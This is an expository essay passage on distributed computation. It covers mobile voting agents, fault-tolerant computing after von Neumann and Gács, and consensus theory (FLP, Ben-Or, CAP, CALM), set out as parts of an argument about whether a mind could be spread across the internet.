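In *How does mobility help distributed systems compute?*, Vining, Esponda and colleagues (2019) kept the majority rule but let the cells move. They placed 255 simulated agents in a square arena 80 units wide. At each step, an agent moves a fixed distance in a straight line and checks the value of every other agent within range. It adopts the majority value among them and itself, or switches its own value if there is a tie. It then picks a new direction at random. They ran 100 random starts for each setting,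 with up to 5,000 steps per run.

Agents that stood still rarely agreed on the right answer. In the hardest case, when the 0s and 1s were almost equally common, they succeeded in more than half of the trials only if they could see 32 units, far enough to cover most of the arena.

Even slow movement helped a great deal. Agents that moved one unit per step and saw only two units around them were right more than 75 per cent of the time for three-quarters of the starting proportions, even though about 60 per cent of them had nobody within range at any given moment. They still failed more than half of the hardest trials. At four units per step, agents with any of the ranges tested did almost as well as if the program had put them in new random places at every step.

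Movement helps the agents agree because it breaks up the patches. An agent that leaves a patch of the less common value will probably meet agents with the more common one and switch. Agents with the more common value also switch, but less often, because there are fewer agents with the other value to meet. In one run that began with 48 per cent 1s, two clusters of 1s had formed by step 150 with a band of 0s between them. The clusters slowly shrank, and by step 830 every agent was 0. On average, the agents reached agreement by the time each had met about 21 per cent of the others.

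Vining and colleagues also tried a less favourable start, with all the 1s on the left and all the 0s on the right. Fast agents with the shortest range then did best, because they mixed before they had exchanged much information. With a longer range, they would have agreed with their own side first.

Fixed cells can solve the task too, if they get information from further away. Vining and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the majority rule succeeded once a few links joined distant parts of the network. In their own comparison, random long-distance links worked about as well as movement in the hardest case and worse in the others. Success depends on mixing information from different regions, and moving parts are one way to do that.

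Mathematicians have proved that no two-state cellular automaton applying a single rule on a ring can identify the majority state in every starting pattern, however many neighbours the rule takes into account (Wagner, Dell'Anna and colleagues, *Density Classification with Non-Unitary Quantum Cellular Automata*, 2024). The proof also covers grids of any dimension and rules that involve chance. An early hand-designed rule classifies about 70 per cent of nearly balanced starting patterns correctly, and rules produced by simulated evolution classify about 80 per cent of all starting patterns correctly.

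The proof assumes that the cells follow the same rule throughout. Henryk Fukś got around this by using two rules in succession. Under the first, each 1 moves a step to the right if the next cell is 0, like a car in one-lane traffic. After two steps, the frozen ring 110001100 becomes 010100101, where the only neighbours with equal values are 0s. The cells then switch to the majority rule, and the pair of 0s grows until it fills the ring. This works for every starting pattern, but the cells have to count steps together to switch at the right time.

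The success of Vining's moving agents refutes the claim that simple parts need lasting links to compute something about the whole population. The proof doesn't show that moving agents are better in general, since Vining's agents also got some trials wrong. The agents did have a fixed organisation, because they all followed the same rule from start to finish. They also all updated at the same moment, unlike the internet's computers.

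Moving parts can in principle compute much more than a majority. Vining and colleagues cite earlier work by Octavio Miramontes and Ricard Solé, who showed that a more complex system of moving, neuron-like agents could imitate logic gates. Logic gates can be combined to perform any calculation a computer can, so moving parts do not in themselves prevent a liquid system from doing the same, though someone still has to arrange the gates into a useful program.

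### Programs for a network of unknown shape

Amorphous computing is an attempt to write programs without knowing how the parts that run them will be connected. Stark (2013), in *Amorphous computing*, imagines a colony of cells that all run the same program but have irregular connections and work at different speeds. A cell has no address and can detect which values its neighbours hold, but it cannot tell the neighbours apart.

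One of his programs is meant to give every cell a different value from all its neighbours. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and whenever it becomes active, it switches if any neighbour has the same value. On a ring of six cells, the values will eventually alternate and stop changing, with probability 1. A ring of five never settles, because an odd number of cells cannot alternate all the way round. The same program works on any finite network that allows a solution, although it may take a very long time.

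In most of Stark's examples, the network can have any shape but keeps that shape while the program runs. These examples show that a program can work without information about the wiring, but not that it can keep working if the wiring changes. One of his more complicated programs does let cells move, die and join during a run. Stark also proved that his strictest version, in which cells get no information beyond the common program, cannot compute some things, and he relaxed that restriction for many of his later examples.

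### Brains that replace their connections

Human brains are the clearest example of general intelligence, and much of the wiring in mammalian brains changes during life. Most neurons last for years, but the proteins in a synapse typically last only days or weeks, and whole synapses appear and disappear.

In 2015, Alessio Attardo, James Fitzgerald and Mark Schnitzer reported how long dendritic spines last in the hippocampus of live mice. Dendritic spines are the tiny bumps on neurons where most excitatory synapses sit, and the hippocampus is needed to form memories of events. The spines lasted one to two weeks on average, which implies that almost all of them are replaced within about six weeks. Spines in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, are more stable, and many last for months.

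The activity of neurons changes as well. Yaniv Ziv and colleagues reported in 2013 that a familiar place activated a different set of cells in the mouse hippocampus each day, with only about 15 to 25 per cent of the cells shared between any two days. But the shared cells still responded to the same locations, so the researchers could work out where a mouse was from its brain activity weeks later.

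Neuroscientists call this kind of change representational drift. Laura Driscoll and colleagues found it in another region, the posterior parietal cortex, when they observed neurons there for a month as mice ran through a virtual maze the animals had already learned. The mice's performance stayed steady, but the set of neurons that carried information about the maze changed greatly over several weeks.

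Researchers disagree about how behaviour stays stable while neural activity drifts. A core of lasting connections may hold the important information, the drift may affect only features of the activity that other brain areas don't use, or those areas may keep adjusting to the changes. If there is a stable core, fixed wiring could still matter, so drift alone does not refute premise 2.

The Hopfield network shows how a memory could outlast all of its original links. Shuffling every link at once erases the picture. If only a tenth of the links get random new strengths, about half of those will be right by chance, so each neuron still receives roughly 94 correct votes and 5 wrong ones. The network can then recall the complete picture, and while it does, the original rule can set the new links to the correct strengths. Another tenth can then change, and after enough rounds the picture is intact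 even though none of the original links are left.

The memory survives because the network restores links as fast as it loses them. Its machines and wiring can change as long as it keeps a rule for restoring links and enough intact links to recall the picture. Strictly speaking, premise 2 is therefore false about memory if "fixed" refers to machines or wiring, although something, such as the network's organisation, must still persist.

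By this standard, the internet's churn is not especially fast. If spines in the mouse hippocampus last one to two weeks on average, roughly 7 to 13 per cent of them disappear each day. In Huston's log of internet routes, only about 0.1 per cent of networks vanished in a day. The comparison is rough, because phones and laptops disconnect much more often and a spine is not equivalent to a network. The bigger difference is that when a network vanishes, BGP restores paths for packets but not anything that the internet as a whole might have learned.

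### What liquid systems have done so far

The evidence for liquid systems comes from a small set of tasks. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of work by the computer scientist Nancy Lynch and her collaborators, lists four insect colony tasks they have modelled: searching for food, agreeing on a new nest, dividing up work and estimating how crowded a place is. They proved properties of these models that agree with what biologists have observed.

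Ant colonies can make better decisions than their members. Feinerman and Korman explain that scouts judge a possible nest by its size, light level and entrance width. The colony decides once enough scouts favour the same site, and larger groups choose more accurately. A single ant, like a human, may change its preference between two options when it sees a third that is worse than both. Whole colonies tend to avoid this inconsistency because they often decide before individual ants have visited all three nests.

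A colony can also react to danger as a unit. In experiments reported in Neuroscience News' *Ant Colonies Behave Like Neural Networks When Making Decisions*, ants abandoned their nest after a severe change in temperature. The size of the change needed to make them leave depended on the size of the colony, and the ants' reactions to one another were the main cause of the response.

All these tasks have a limited range of outcomes, such as a nest, a route or a decision to leave. Gershenson notes that engineers have used swarm methods mainly for optimisation, while neural networks have also learned to classify, recognise, generalise and remember sequences. Vining and colleagues suggest that this is because solid networks can build stable layers that process an image or a set of symbols in stages. When the parts keep changing places, preserving intermediate results that are spread across many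 of them is difficult, "or perhaps impossible".

No liquid system made of simple parts has shown general intelligence. Social insects have existed for 100 to 150 million years without their colonies evolving it, but this is weak evidence because a colony may survive well without it. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé and colleagues class slime moulds and immune systems as basal cognition, simple abilities that need no neurons. They argue that more complex systems of this kind may be possible, because evolution and experiments have produced only a narrow range of designs.

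The closest thing to a liquid network with general ability is human society. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, place networks on a spectrum from solid to liquid and suggest that human social life can be seen as a form of liquid intelligence. People meet, separate and meet again, and often keep up relationships for years with only brief contact. But each person already has general intelligence before joining the network.

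## What fault tolerance can and cannot supply

A memory can outlast its parts only if something corrects the errors they make. According to the first half of premise 4, people must design this error correction. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how a machine can be more reliable than its components. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) reports that he had guessed this was possible because animal brains reliably carry out long chains of computation with noisy parts.

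### How an unprotected memory fades

Von Neumann's simplest example is a component that stores one bit by feeding its output back into its input. Each cycle has a probability ε of an error, which flips the bit.

Let ρ be the probability that the bit is correct now. It will be correct after the next cycle if it is correct now and no error occurs, or if it is wrong now and an error flips it. The new probability is therefore (1−ε)ρ + ε(1−ρ). Subtracting ½ from this gives (1−2ε)(ρ−½), so each cycle multiplies the memory's advantage over a coin toss by 1−2ε. After s cycles, the advantage is (1−2ε)^s times its initial value.

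Suppose ε is 0.01 and the bit is certain to be correct at first, so its advantage is 0.5. After 100 cycles the advantage is 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.066, so the memory is right only about 57 per cent of the time. After 500 cycles the memory is practically a coin toss, even though the component still works 99 per cent of the time.

### Three copies and a vote

To tolerate faults, von Neumann proposed building three copies of a machine, giving them the same input, and connecting their outputs to a "majority organ", which outputs whichever value at least two of its three inputs have.

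If each copy is wrong with probability η (eta), independently of the others, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3η²(1−η), and the chance that all three are wrong is η³. Together these make 3η² − 2η³, the probability that the majority is wrong. But the majority organ is also unreliable and makes an error with probability ε. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ fails. The total probability of a wrong output is

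ε + (1−2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Suppose ε is 0.01 and each copy is wrong 20 per cent of the time. One vote reduces the error rate to about 11 per cent. Taking another vote on three such results, and repeating the process, reduces it to 4.4 per cent, then 1.6, then 1.1. It never reaches zero because each new vote adds errors of its own.

To find where it settles, we look for an η that a vote leaves unchanged. One solution is always ½, since a vote among coin tosses is another coin toss. The useful solution is

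η₀ = ½(1 − √((1−6ε)/(1−2ε))).

For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.0103, barely above the error of a single majority organ. For ε = 0.1, it is about 0.146. At ε = 1/6 the square root is zero and η₀ merges with ½, and above 1/6 there is no such solution. If ε is 0.2, for example, repeated voting raises an error of 20 per cent to 26 per cent, then 30, then 33, and so on towards 50.

The limit of 1/6 applies when all three inputs are supposed to agree. A useful circuit also has to combine inputs that may differ, and in those steps errors add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann alternated the two kinds of step, and his proof that the circuits worked required ε to be below 0.0073. Mathematicians have since replaced this figure with exact thresholds for gates with any odd number of inputs, according to *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018). For gates with two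 inputs, *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) proves an exact threshold for formulas, which are circuits that use each gate's output only once. Noisy gates can compute any function reliably below this threshold but not at it.

The copies in each vote have to fail independently, so this method triples the number of components with each further step of the computation. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many components, a factor von Neumann compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

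### Multiplexing

Voting also leaves the last component unprotected. A single majority organ produces the final answer, so the answer is wrong at least as often as that organ fails, no matter how many copies feed into it.

Von Neumann removed this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of N wires, a method he called multiplexing. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Because the answer is the state of a whole bundle, no single component can spoil it.

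Each gate in the original design becomes N gates working side by side, followed by a restoring stage, which is needed because computing with bundles spreads errors. If 5 per cent of the wires in each of two bundles are wrong, up to about 10 per cent may be wrong in the output bundle. The restoring stage splits each wire into three, shuffles them and takes a majority vote among each new group of three. If the voting components make no errors, this reduces the share of wrong wires from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

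Without the shuffling, wires with the same error would stay together and outvote the correct ones. Vining's agents similarly broke up patches of the wrong value by moving.

For gates that err 0.5 per cent of the time, von Neumann's formula gives a 3 per cent chance of malfunction with 1,000 wires per bundle, about 3 in 10 billion with 10,000, and about 1 in 10¹⁸ with 20,000. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time, but not unreasonable for something as small as neurons.

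### Reliable computing without reliable wiring

Von Neumann assumed that components could fail but that the wiring between them was reliable. In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, the computer scientist Peter Gács (1986) objected that the wires are intricately arranged, that some must be very long in a large machine, and that longer wires are more likely to fail. He wanted a computer made only of identical, unreliable cells that each communicate with their nearest neighbours.

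A plain majority vote among neighbours is not enough, because it can leave patches of wrong values, as it did in the density classification task. For example, a square block of 1s on a two-dimensional grid of 0s never shrinks, because even a corner cell has two neighbours with a 1, which together with its own 1 make three votes out of five.

The mathematician Andrei Toom found that a lopsided vote works, in which each cell takes the majority of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The cell at the north-east corner of the block has a 0 to its north and a 0 to its east, so it becomes 0. This exposes new corners, and the block shrinks diagonally until it is gone. If errors are rare enough, the grid removes such blocks faster than new ones build up, and a large enough grid can store a bit for as long as we like.

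In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) proved that when all cells update together, a majority vote within a cell's immediate neighbourhood protects a bit if and only if the pattern of voting cells would look different after a half-turn.

Such a grid can keep either value of a bit even when the noise favours the other one, provided its cells follow suitable rules, as Chakraborty and Lee (2026) proved in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*. A passive memory such as a magnet cannot do this. A magnet stores a bit in the direction most of its atoms point, and if a steady outside field favours one direction, however weakly, making the magnet larger doesn't make the other direction last longer.

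In one of their examples, each cell applies two rules at its own random times, so the memory doesn't need a shared clock. One rule sets the cell to 1 if it or its left or right neighbour is 1, and the other sets it to 0 if it or the neighbour above or below is 0. A block of wrong 1s therefore spreads sideways but loses its top and bottom rows until it disappears.

Storing a bit is easier than computing. Gács describes a three-dimensional computer in which each cell of an ordinary one-dimensional machine becomes a sheet of cells with the same value. The cells correct one another within each sheet by Toom's rule, then compute across the sheets. The design is simple, but all the cells have to update together. Nobody could build it to an arbitrary size, because correcting errors produces heat and each cell deep inside a solid block would need its own way to get rid of it.

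In a single row of cells, a block of errors has no corners to wear away. At the edge of a long run of 1s, a cell's neighbours don't show whether the 1s or the 0s beyond them are the error. Gács solved this by grouping cells into colonies. Each colony runs a program that makes it behave like one larger, more reliable cell. These larger cells form colonies of their own, and so on. He proved that such a row can carry out any computation reliably if its cells fail rarely enough.

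The colonies are organised only by the values stored in their cells, not by special wiring. Errors can damage this organisation like any other data, so part of the program has to keep repairing it. Gács concluded that information stored anywhere in a machine made of unreliable parts "must be actively maintained". He explained in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2018) that running two computers and comparing them occasionally would not be enough, because both would probably have made errors by the next comparison.

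That paper, first published in 2001, also does without the shared clock. For small amounts of information, every cell can start in the same state, and the colonies form by themselves. This fault tolerance is not spontaneous, however, because Gács designed the rule that produces it, and errors can change a cell's state but never its rule.

The rule is also extremely complicated. In *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024) simulated part of a simplified version with 293 bits in each cell and 271 cells in each colony. They had to correct errors in a published guide to the design before it would run. Even without the higher levels of colonies, the cells recovered from 500 steps in which noise randomized half of them at every step. When noise randomized 60 per cent, they did not recover their original state.

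### Assumptions that fail on the internet

These results depend on assumptions about how parts fail. In *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays* (1989), Gács assumes, among other things, that faults are independent, temporary and "do not conspire".

Majority voting works well when copies of a system fail independently. If three copies are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if a shared cause, such as a faulty software update, makes all the copies wrong together one time in a thousand, the majority is wrong at least 0.1 per cent of the time, and even 20,000 copies could not reduce the error rate below that.

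Gács's 1986 proof allows some dependence between errors. For any k chosen places and moments, the probability of errors at all of them must be at most pᵏ, where p is a small number. If p is 1 per cent, the chance that two chosen cells fail together in a given step is at most 1 in 10,000, and for three cells it is at most 1 in a million. A shared fault breaks this condition because it affects a hundred machines as easily as two. Shared faults are normal on the internet because many of its computers run the same operating systems, depend on the same cloud companies and install the same updates.

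Von Neumann admitted that his assumption was unrealistic. He expected a real component's chance of failure to depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings, but he did not do the harder calculation that this would require.

Faults on the internet are often permanent too. In Gács's model, a cell that makes an error follows its rule again at the next step. A discarded laptop never does, and a hacked one may follow a different rule from then on. Gács thought that many of his techniques would carry over to permanent failures, but noted that nobody had studied such failures in the same generality.

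Attackers cause a further problem because they can choose where the errors go. Suppose 20 per cent of the wires entering von Neumann's restoring stage are wrong. If they are scattered at random, about 10 per cent of its outputs will be wrong. An attacker who controls those wires and knows how they are shuffled can put two of them into each group of three until they run out. The wrong wires then outvote the correct one in 30 per cent of the groups, so the restoring stage raises the error rate from 20 to 30 per cent. Gács allows a faulty cell to take any value, including the most harmful one, but he assumes that cells fail at random.

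His cells also have neighbours in known positions, and von Neumann's circuits follow a complete wiring plan. Von Neumann thought multiplexing followed a fixed plan "too slavishly" to be a good model of the nervous system. A program spread over the internet would have even less fixed structure to rely on, because its computers may have different neighbours tomorrow. The moving agents in the previous section show that some voting can work without fixed neighbours, but none of those agents deviated from the rule they shared.

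### What internet protocols protect

The internet's fault tolerance works well for the job engineers gave it. Most internet applications send data using the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). The current standard, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, published by the internet standards body IETF, specifies a "reliable, in-order, byte-stream service" for applications. The receiving computer puts packets in order, gets missing ones resent, discards duplicates, and checks each packet for damage in transit using a checksum, a short number calculated from the data.

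None of this protects the data before it is sent or after it arrives. If a computer adds two and two and gets five, TCP will deliver the five without detecting the error.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why a reliable network can't by itself make an application reliable. Suppose a program copies a file from one computer to another. The network may lose or alter part of it, but the disk may also return bad data, either computer's memory may make an error, or one of the computers may crash halfway through. Even a perfect network would remove only the first of these problems. The copying program should therefore read the finished copy back from the disk, calculate its checksum, compare this with the original's and try again if they differ. The program then needs a reliable network only to keep retries from slowing it down.

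A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked every packet on each link between gateways, the machines that connected one local network to another, but did not check data while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. Many of an operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly. Some were damaged, and their owners had to compare the files by hand with old printouts.

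Acknowledgements, which confirm that a message has arrived, have a similar gap. Saltzer and his co-authors point out that this confirmation is usually of little use to a program, which depends on whether the other computer did what the message asked. Only the program at the other end can report that.

Suppose an intelligence is spread over 1,000 computers, each holding a different part of what it has learned and each online 99 per cent of the time. If their outages are independent, all the parts are available at once only about 0.004 per cent of the time. With three copies of each part on separate computers, the figure rises to 99.9 per cent. But TCP only carries messages between the computers, so other software has to decide where the copies go, make new ones when a computer leaves for good, and update all of them when the intelligence learns something. Updating them requires the computers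 to agree on which version is the latest.

### Design and selection

Von Neumann and Gács designed the constructions above, knowing what they wanted their machines to do. But fault tolerance doesn't always need a designer, since living things have it without one. *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2023) cites experiments in which researchers removed genes one at a time from a species of yeast and found that only 19 per cent were essential for survival. It also notes that human brains can lose many neurons with little effect on thinking.

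McCourt and his co-authors then tested whether selection alone could produce error correction. They simulated small networks in which each node is 0 or 1 and updates according to the values of a few other nodes. Noise flipped each node about 1 per cent of the time. Each network received two input bits and, several steps later, had to correctly answer a simple logical question, such as whether both bits were 1. Networks that answered correctly more often were more likely to be kept and varied.

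The researchers started 150 populations from random networks. More than 80 per cent of the evolved networks had a lower error rate than a single node, and the median error rate was almost ten times lower. The networks had evolved error-correcting codes. A typical network settled into one of two patterns, one for each answer, which differed in nearly every node. If noise flipped a node, the network was still much closer to the right pattern and returned to it within a step or two.

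The scoring criteria didn't include codes or redundancy, but the researchers chose the task, scored the answers, and left noise out of the last step. The networks were also tiny, so the experiment doesn't show that selection could protect a computation as large as a mind.

Error correction may evolve without selection for accuracy. Ravasio, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order*, found that simulated DNA-copying enzymes evolved proofreading when selected only for speed, because a wrong letter delays the copying of the next one. *When proofreading improves both speed and accuracy* (2026) derives the conditions for this, which depend on how long the delays last and how much they vary.

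Still, a large collection of parts is not automatically fault tolerant. Pajouheshgar and his co-authors looked for new rules that would let a grid of cells store a bit. There are 2⁵¹² possible rules for a cell that reads a three-by-three block, and a rule picked at random has a negligible chance of working. They used gradient training to make each rule better at erasing blocks of errors. Even with this training, only 37 of 1,000 runs produced a robust memory.

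The working rules were not fragile, however. Each is a list of 512 outputs, and for two of the trained rules and one lopsided majority vote, it took at least about 50 random changes to the list to bring the chance of still having a memory below half.

The first half of premise 4 is false as a general claim, because selection can produce fault tolerance that nobody designed. A weaker version is still true, which is that some process has to favour systems that keep working when their parts fail, or favour something else that error correction improves, such as copying speed. Nothing on the internet does this for the network as a whole, for the same reason that nothing solves its credit assignment problem. Individual programs may be different if they compete and copy themselves.

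An intelligence could also use fault tolerance that people designed for other purposes, such as storage that keeps several copies of every file. By Saltzer's argument, such storage would protect the files but not the computation that uses them. The intelligence's own software would still have to detect when a machine had stopped or returned a wrong result, and redo the work from a saved copy.

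## Whether a mind needs its parts to be synchronised

Copies of a memory on separate computers are useful only if the computers can agree on which copy is the latest. This takes synchronisation, which, according to premise 4, people have to design, as they do fault tolerance. According to premise 3, the internet's computers also share no clock. How much this matters depends on how closely a mind needs to synchronise its parts, and brains seem to need less synchronisation than a bank's database does.

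### Which event came first

Suppose computers in Tokyo and London, about 10,000 km apart, each hold a copy of a note about a shop. The Tokyo computer changes its copy to "open", and 20 milliseconds later the London computer changes its copy to "closed". Each sends its change to the other, but the messages take at least 50 milliseconds, so each computer makes its change before the other's message arrives. If both clocks were exact, comparing the times of the changes would show that "closed" is newer. But if the Tokyo clock is 30 milliseconds fast and the London clock is 30 milliseconds slow, "open" will wrongly appear newer.

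In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1978) defined the order of events without using clocks. Under his definition, one event happened before another if both took place on the same machine in that order, or if the first was the sending of a message and the second was its arrival. If a happened before b and b before c, then a also happened before c. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. The two changes to the note are concurrent, because no message from either machine could have reached the other in time to affect the other change.

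Lamport later wrote that he took the idea from special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have caused the other.

Machines can still agree on an order, though it will be partly arbitrary. In Lamport's method, each machine keeps a counter that goes up with every event. Each message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. If the Tokyo computer makes its change at count 6 and sends its message at 7, and the London computer made its change at count 2 and is at 3 when the message arrives, London's counter moves to 8. Sorting by count, with a fixed ranking of machines to break ties, gives every machine the same list. Causes always come before their effects in this list, but London's change comes before Tokyo's even though it happened later.

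The method also cannot account for events outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The friend's request may get the lower number, because the phone call didn't pass through the network.

Agreeing on the order of commands is enough to make many computers behave like one. If they all start in the same state and carry out the same commands in the same order, they stay in the same state. But before a machine carries out a command, it must have received messages from all the others showing that no earlier command is on its way, so a single failed machine stops the whole system. Lamport pointed out that without some measure of physical time, there is no way to distinguish a failed machine from one that has paused.

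### The consensus theorem

In an asynchronous system, messages can take any amount of time and the machines share no clock. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in such a system if even one machine may stop.

In their version of the problem, each machine starts with a 0 or a 1. Two machines must never decide on different values, and both values must be possible outcomes, which excludes protocols that always choose 0. Fischer and his co-authors proved that every such protocol has a possible run in which no machine ever decides, even though at most one machine stops and every message to a working machine arrives. Their other assumptions, except those about timing, are also favourable. The network never alters or duplicates a message, and a faulty machine stops without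 sending anything false.

The proof begins by showing that some starting state is undecided, meaning that it could still lead to either value. Suppose there are three machines, and the protocol chooses 0 if they all start with 0 and 1 if they all start with 1. Changing one machine at a time takes us from the first case to the second: 000, 100, 110, 111. If every starting state had a fixed outcome, the outcome would have to switch somewhere along the way. Say it switches between 100, which always gives 0, and 110, which always gives 1. These differ only in the middle machine. If that machine stops before it sends anything, the other two are in the same situation in both cases and must reach the same decision. This contradicts the assumption that 100 always gives 0 and 110 always gives 1, so at least one starting state is undecided.

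Next, Fischer and his co-authors showed that the system can stay undecided however many messages arrive. Suppose the system is undecided and a message m is waiting for machine P. The network may deliver m now or after some other messages. The claim is that at least one of these choices leaves the system undecided after m arrives.

Suppose the opposite, that delivering m always settles the outcome. Since both outcomes are still possible, delivering m must settle it as 0 at some moments and as 1 at others. There must then be a moment when delivering a single other message, n, before m changes the outcome, so that m alone gives 0 and n followed by m gives 1 (or the reverse, for which the argument is the same). There are two cases.

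- If n is for a different machine, the order of the two deliveries makes no difference to either machine. Delivering m and then n leads to the same state as n and then m. But the outcome was already 0 in one case and is 1 in the other, which is a contradiction.
- If n is also for P, suppose P goes silent before either message arrives. The protocol has to tolerate one stopped machine, so the others eventually decide without P. But P may only have been slow. If it now receives m, the outcome must be 0, and if it receives n and then m, the outcome must be 1. Both outcomes are still possible after the others have made a final decision, which is again a contradiction.

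We repeat this step, letting the machines take turns. At each turn, we time the delivery of the machine's oldest waiting message so that the system stays undecided. Every message arrives and every machine keeps running, but no machine ever decides. Gilbert and Lynch (2012) point out in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that no machine fails in this run. The possibility that one has failed is enough to prevent a decision, because the protocol must always be ready to continue without it.

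### Ways round the theorem

The theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement, but it doesn't imply that real machines usually fail to agree. The endless run requires every message to arrive at the wrong moment, and The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* notes that the probability of such a run can be arbitrarily small. Fischer and his co-authors wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". They also gave a protocol that always reaches agreement if a majority of the machines are running at the start and none of them stops later.

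*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, a survey, lists four ways to get around the theorem: randomness, assumptions about timing, services that detect failures, and stronger ways of synchronising machines. An example of the last, which the internet lacks, is a shared cable that delivers every broadcast to all machines in the same order. Turek and Shasha (1992) explain in *The Many Faces of Consensus in Distributed Systems* that machines on such a cable can agree by adopting the first value any of them broadcasts.

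The quickest answer to the theorem used randomness. Fischer and his co-authors had already circulated their result in a 1982 report, and a year later *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) presented a randomised protocol that works as long as a majority of the machines keep running. With five machines, of which up to two may stop, each round goes as follows.

1. Each machine sends its value to all five and waits for three values. If all three are the same, it proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends a question mark.
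2. Each machine waits for three of these second messages. If all three propose the same value, it decides on that value. If only one or two do, it adopts the value for the next round. If none do, it tosses a coin to choose its next value.

Two machines can never propose different values in the same round, because each value would need support from three of the five machines. If one machine decides, at least three machines proposed its value, so any other machine that receives messages from three of the five will get at least one of those proposals. All the machines still running then start the next round with this value and decide on it.

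When all five toss coins, they get the same result with probability 1/16. The chance that this has never happened is about 0.16 per cent after 100 such rounds, and it keeps shrinking towards zero, so the endless run is still possible but has probability zero. But Ben-Or warned that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of machines, unless the number that can fail is at most about the square root of the total. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2022), a blog on distributed computing, it took 15 years for anyone to prove that the expected time is finite when an adversary controls the delays.

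Later protocols are much faster. Turek and Shasha describe one in which the machines share a counter and each coin toss adds or subtracts 1. The machines reach a decision once the counter has moved far enough in one direction. With n machines this takes roughly n² tosses, so about 2,500 for 50 machines.

Most working systems rely on timing instead. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) considers networks whose timing is only partly predictable. In one version, there is a limit on how long messages take, but it is unknown. In another, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, when the network has settled down. The paper's protocols never produce conflicting decisions, even before the network settles, and they finish once it has stayed settled for long enough.

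To survive t crashes, these protocols need at least 2t + 1 machines, or 3t + 1 if faulty machines may send false messages, as a hacked computer might. Gilbert and Lynch cite a later proof that t + 2 synchronous rounds are enough when machines only crash. Four rounds are therefore enough for five computers that tolerate two crashes, which takes a fifth of a second if each message takes 50 milliseconds.

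All of these protocols need a known number of machines, because otherwise a machine cannot tell whether it has heard from a majority. Churn makes it hard to know this number for the internet as a whole, since there is no list of everyone who is online. The digital currency Bitcoin works without a list by making computers compete to solve puzzles, so that influence depends on computing power. But it adds a block of transactions only about once every ten minutes, and users often wait for six blocks before they treat a payment as final. Strangers can therefore reach consensus over the internet, but much too slowly to hold a conversation.

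### When the network splits

A separate problem arises when a fault cuts the network in two. In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that a divided system cannot be both consistent (every answer is correct and up to date) and available (every request gets an answer). Gilbert and Lynch later proved this.

Suppose someone in Tokyo changes the shop's note, and the link to London breaks before the change reaches the computer there. If someone asks the London computer whether the shop is open, it can answer from its old copy, which may be wrong, or wait for a connection that may never return. No software can avoid this choice, because the London computer has received the same data whether or not the note has changed.

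Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, objects that the theorem uses "available" in an odd sense. A service that takes a week to answer still counts as available, although most people would call it broken. He thinks it is more useful to ask which operations have to wait for the network. If the memory must behave like a single up-to-date copy, both reading and writing have to wait. If the machines only need to see all changes in the same order, possibly late, reading or writing can be immediate, but not both. If they only need to see causes before effects, neither has to wait. For example, someone in a tunnel can read their phone's calendar and add appointments, and the phone passes them on when it has a signal again.

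### How much of thinking needs agreement

Whether a network-wide mind would need the strict kind of memory depends on what it is doing. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes a theorem that a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, which means that new information can add to its conclusions but never cancel them.

For example, suppose a million computers each hold some patients' records. If one of them finds a patient who had a bad reaction to a drug, it can report that such a reaction exists, and no other record can make that report false. To conclude that *no* patient has ever had a bad reaction, the system has to get a reply from every computer and make sure that no record is still in transit.

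A lot of thinking needs only one part of a system to succeed, as in finding a proof, a counterexample or a word that fits a crossword clue. But everyday reasoning also depends on conclusions that later facts may overturn, for example that a colleague who hasn't replied is on holiday. The system can hold such conclusions provisionally and revise them as messages arrive, but its parts have to coordinate when it must treat one as final.

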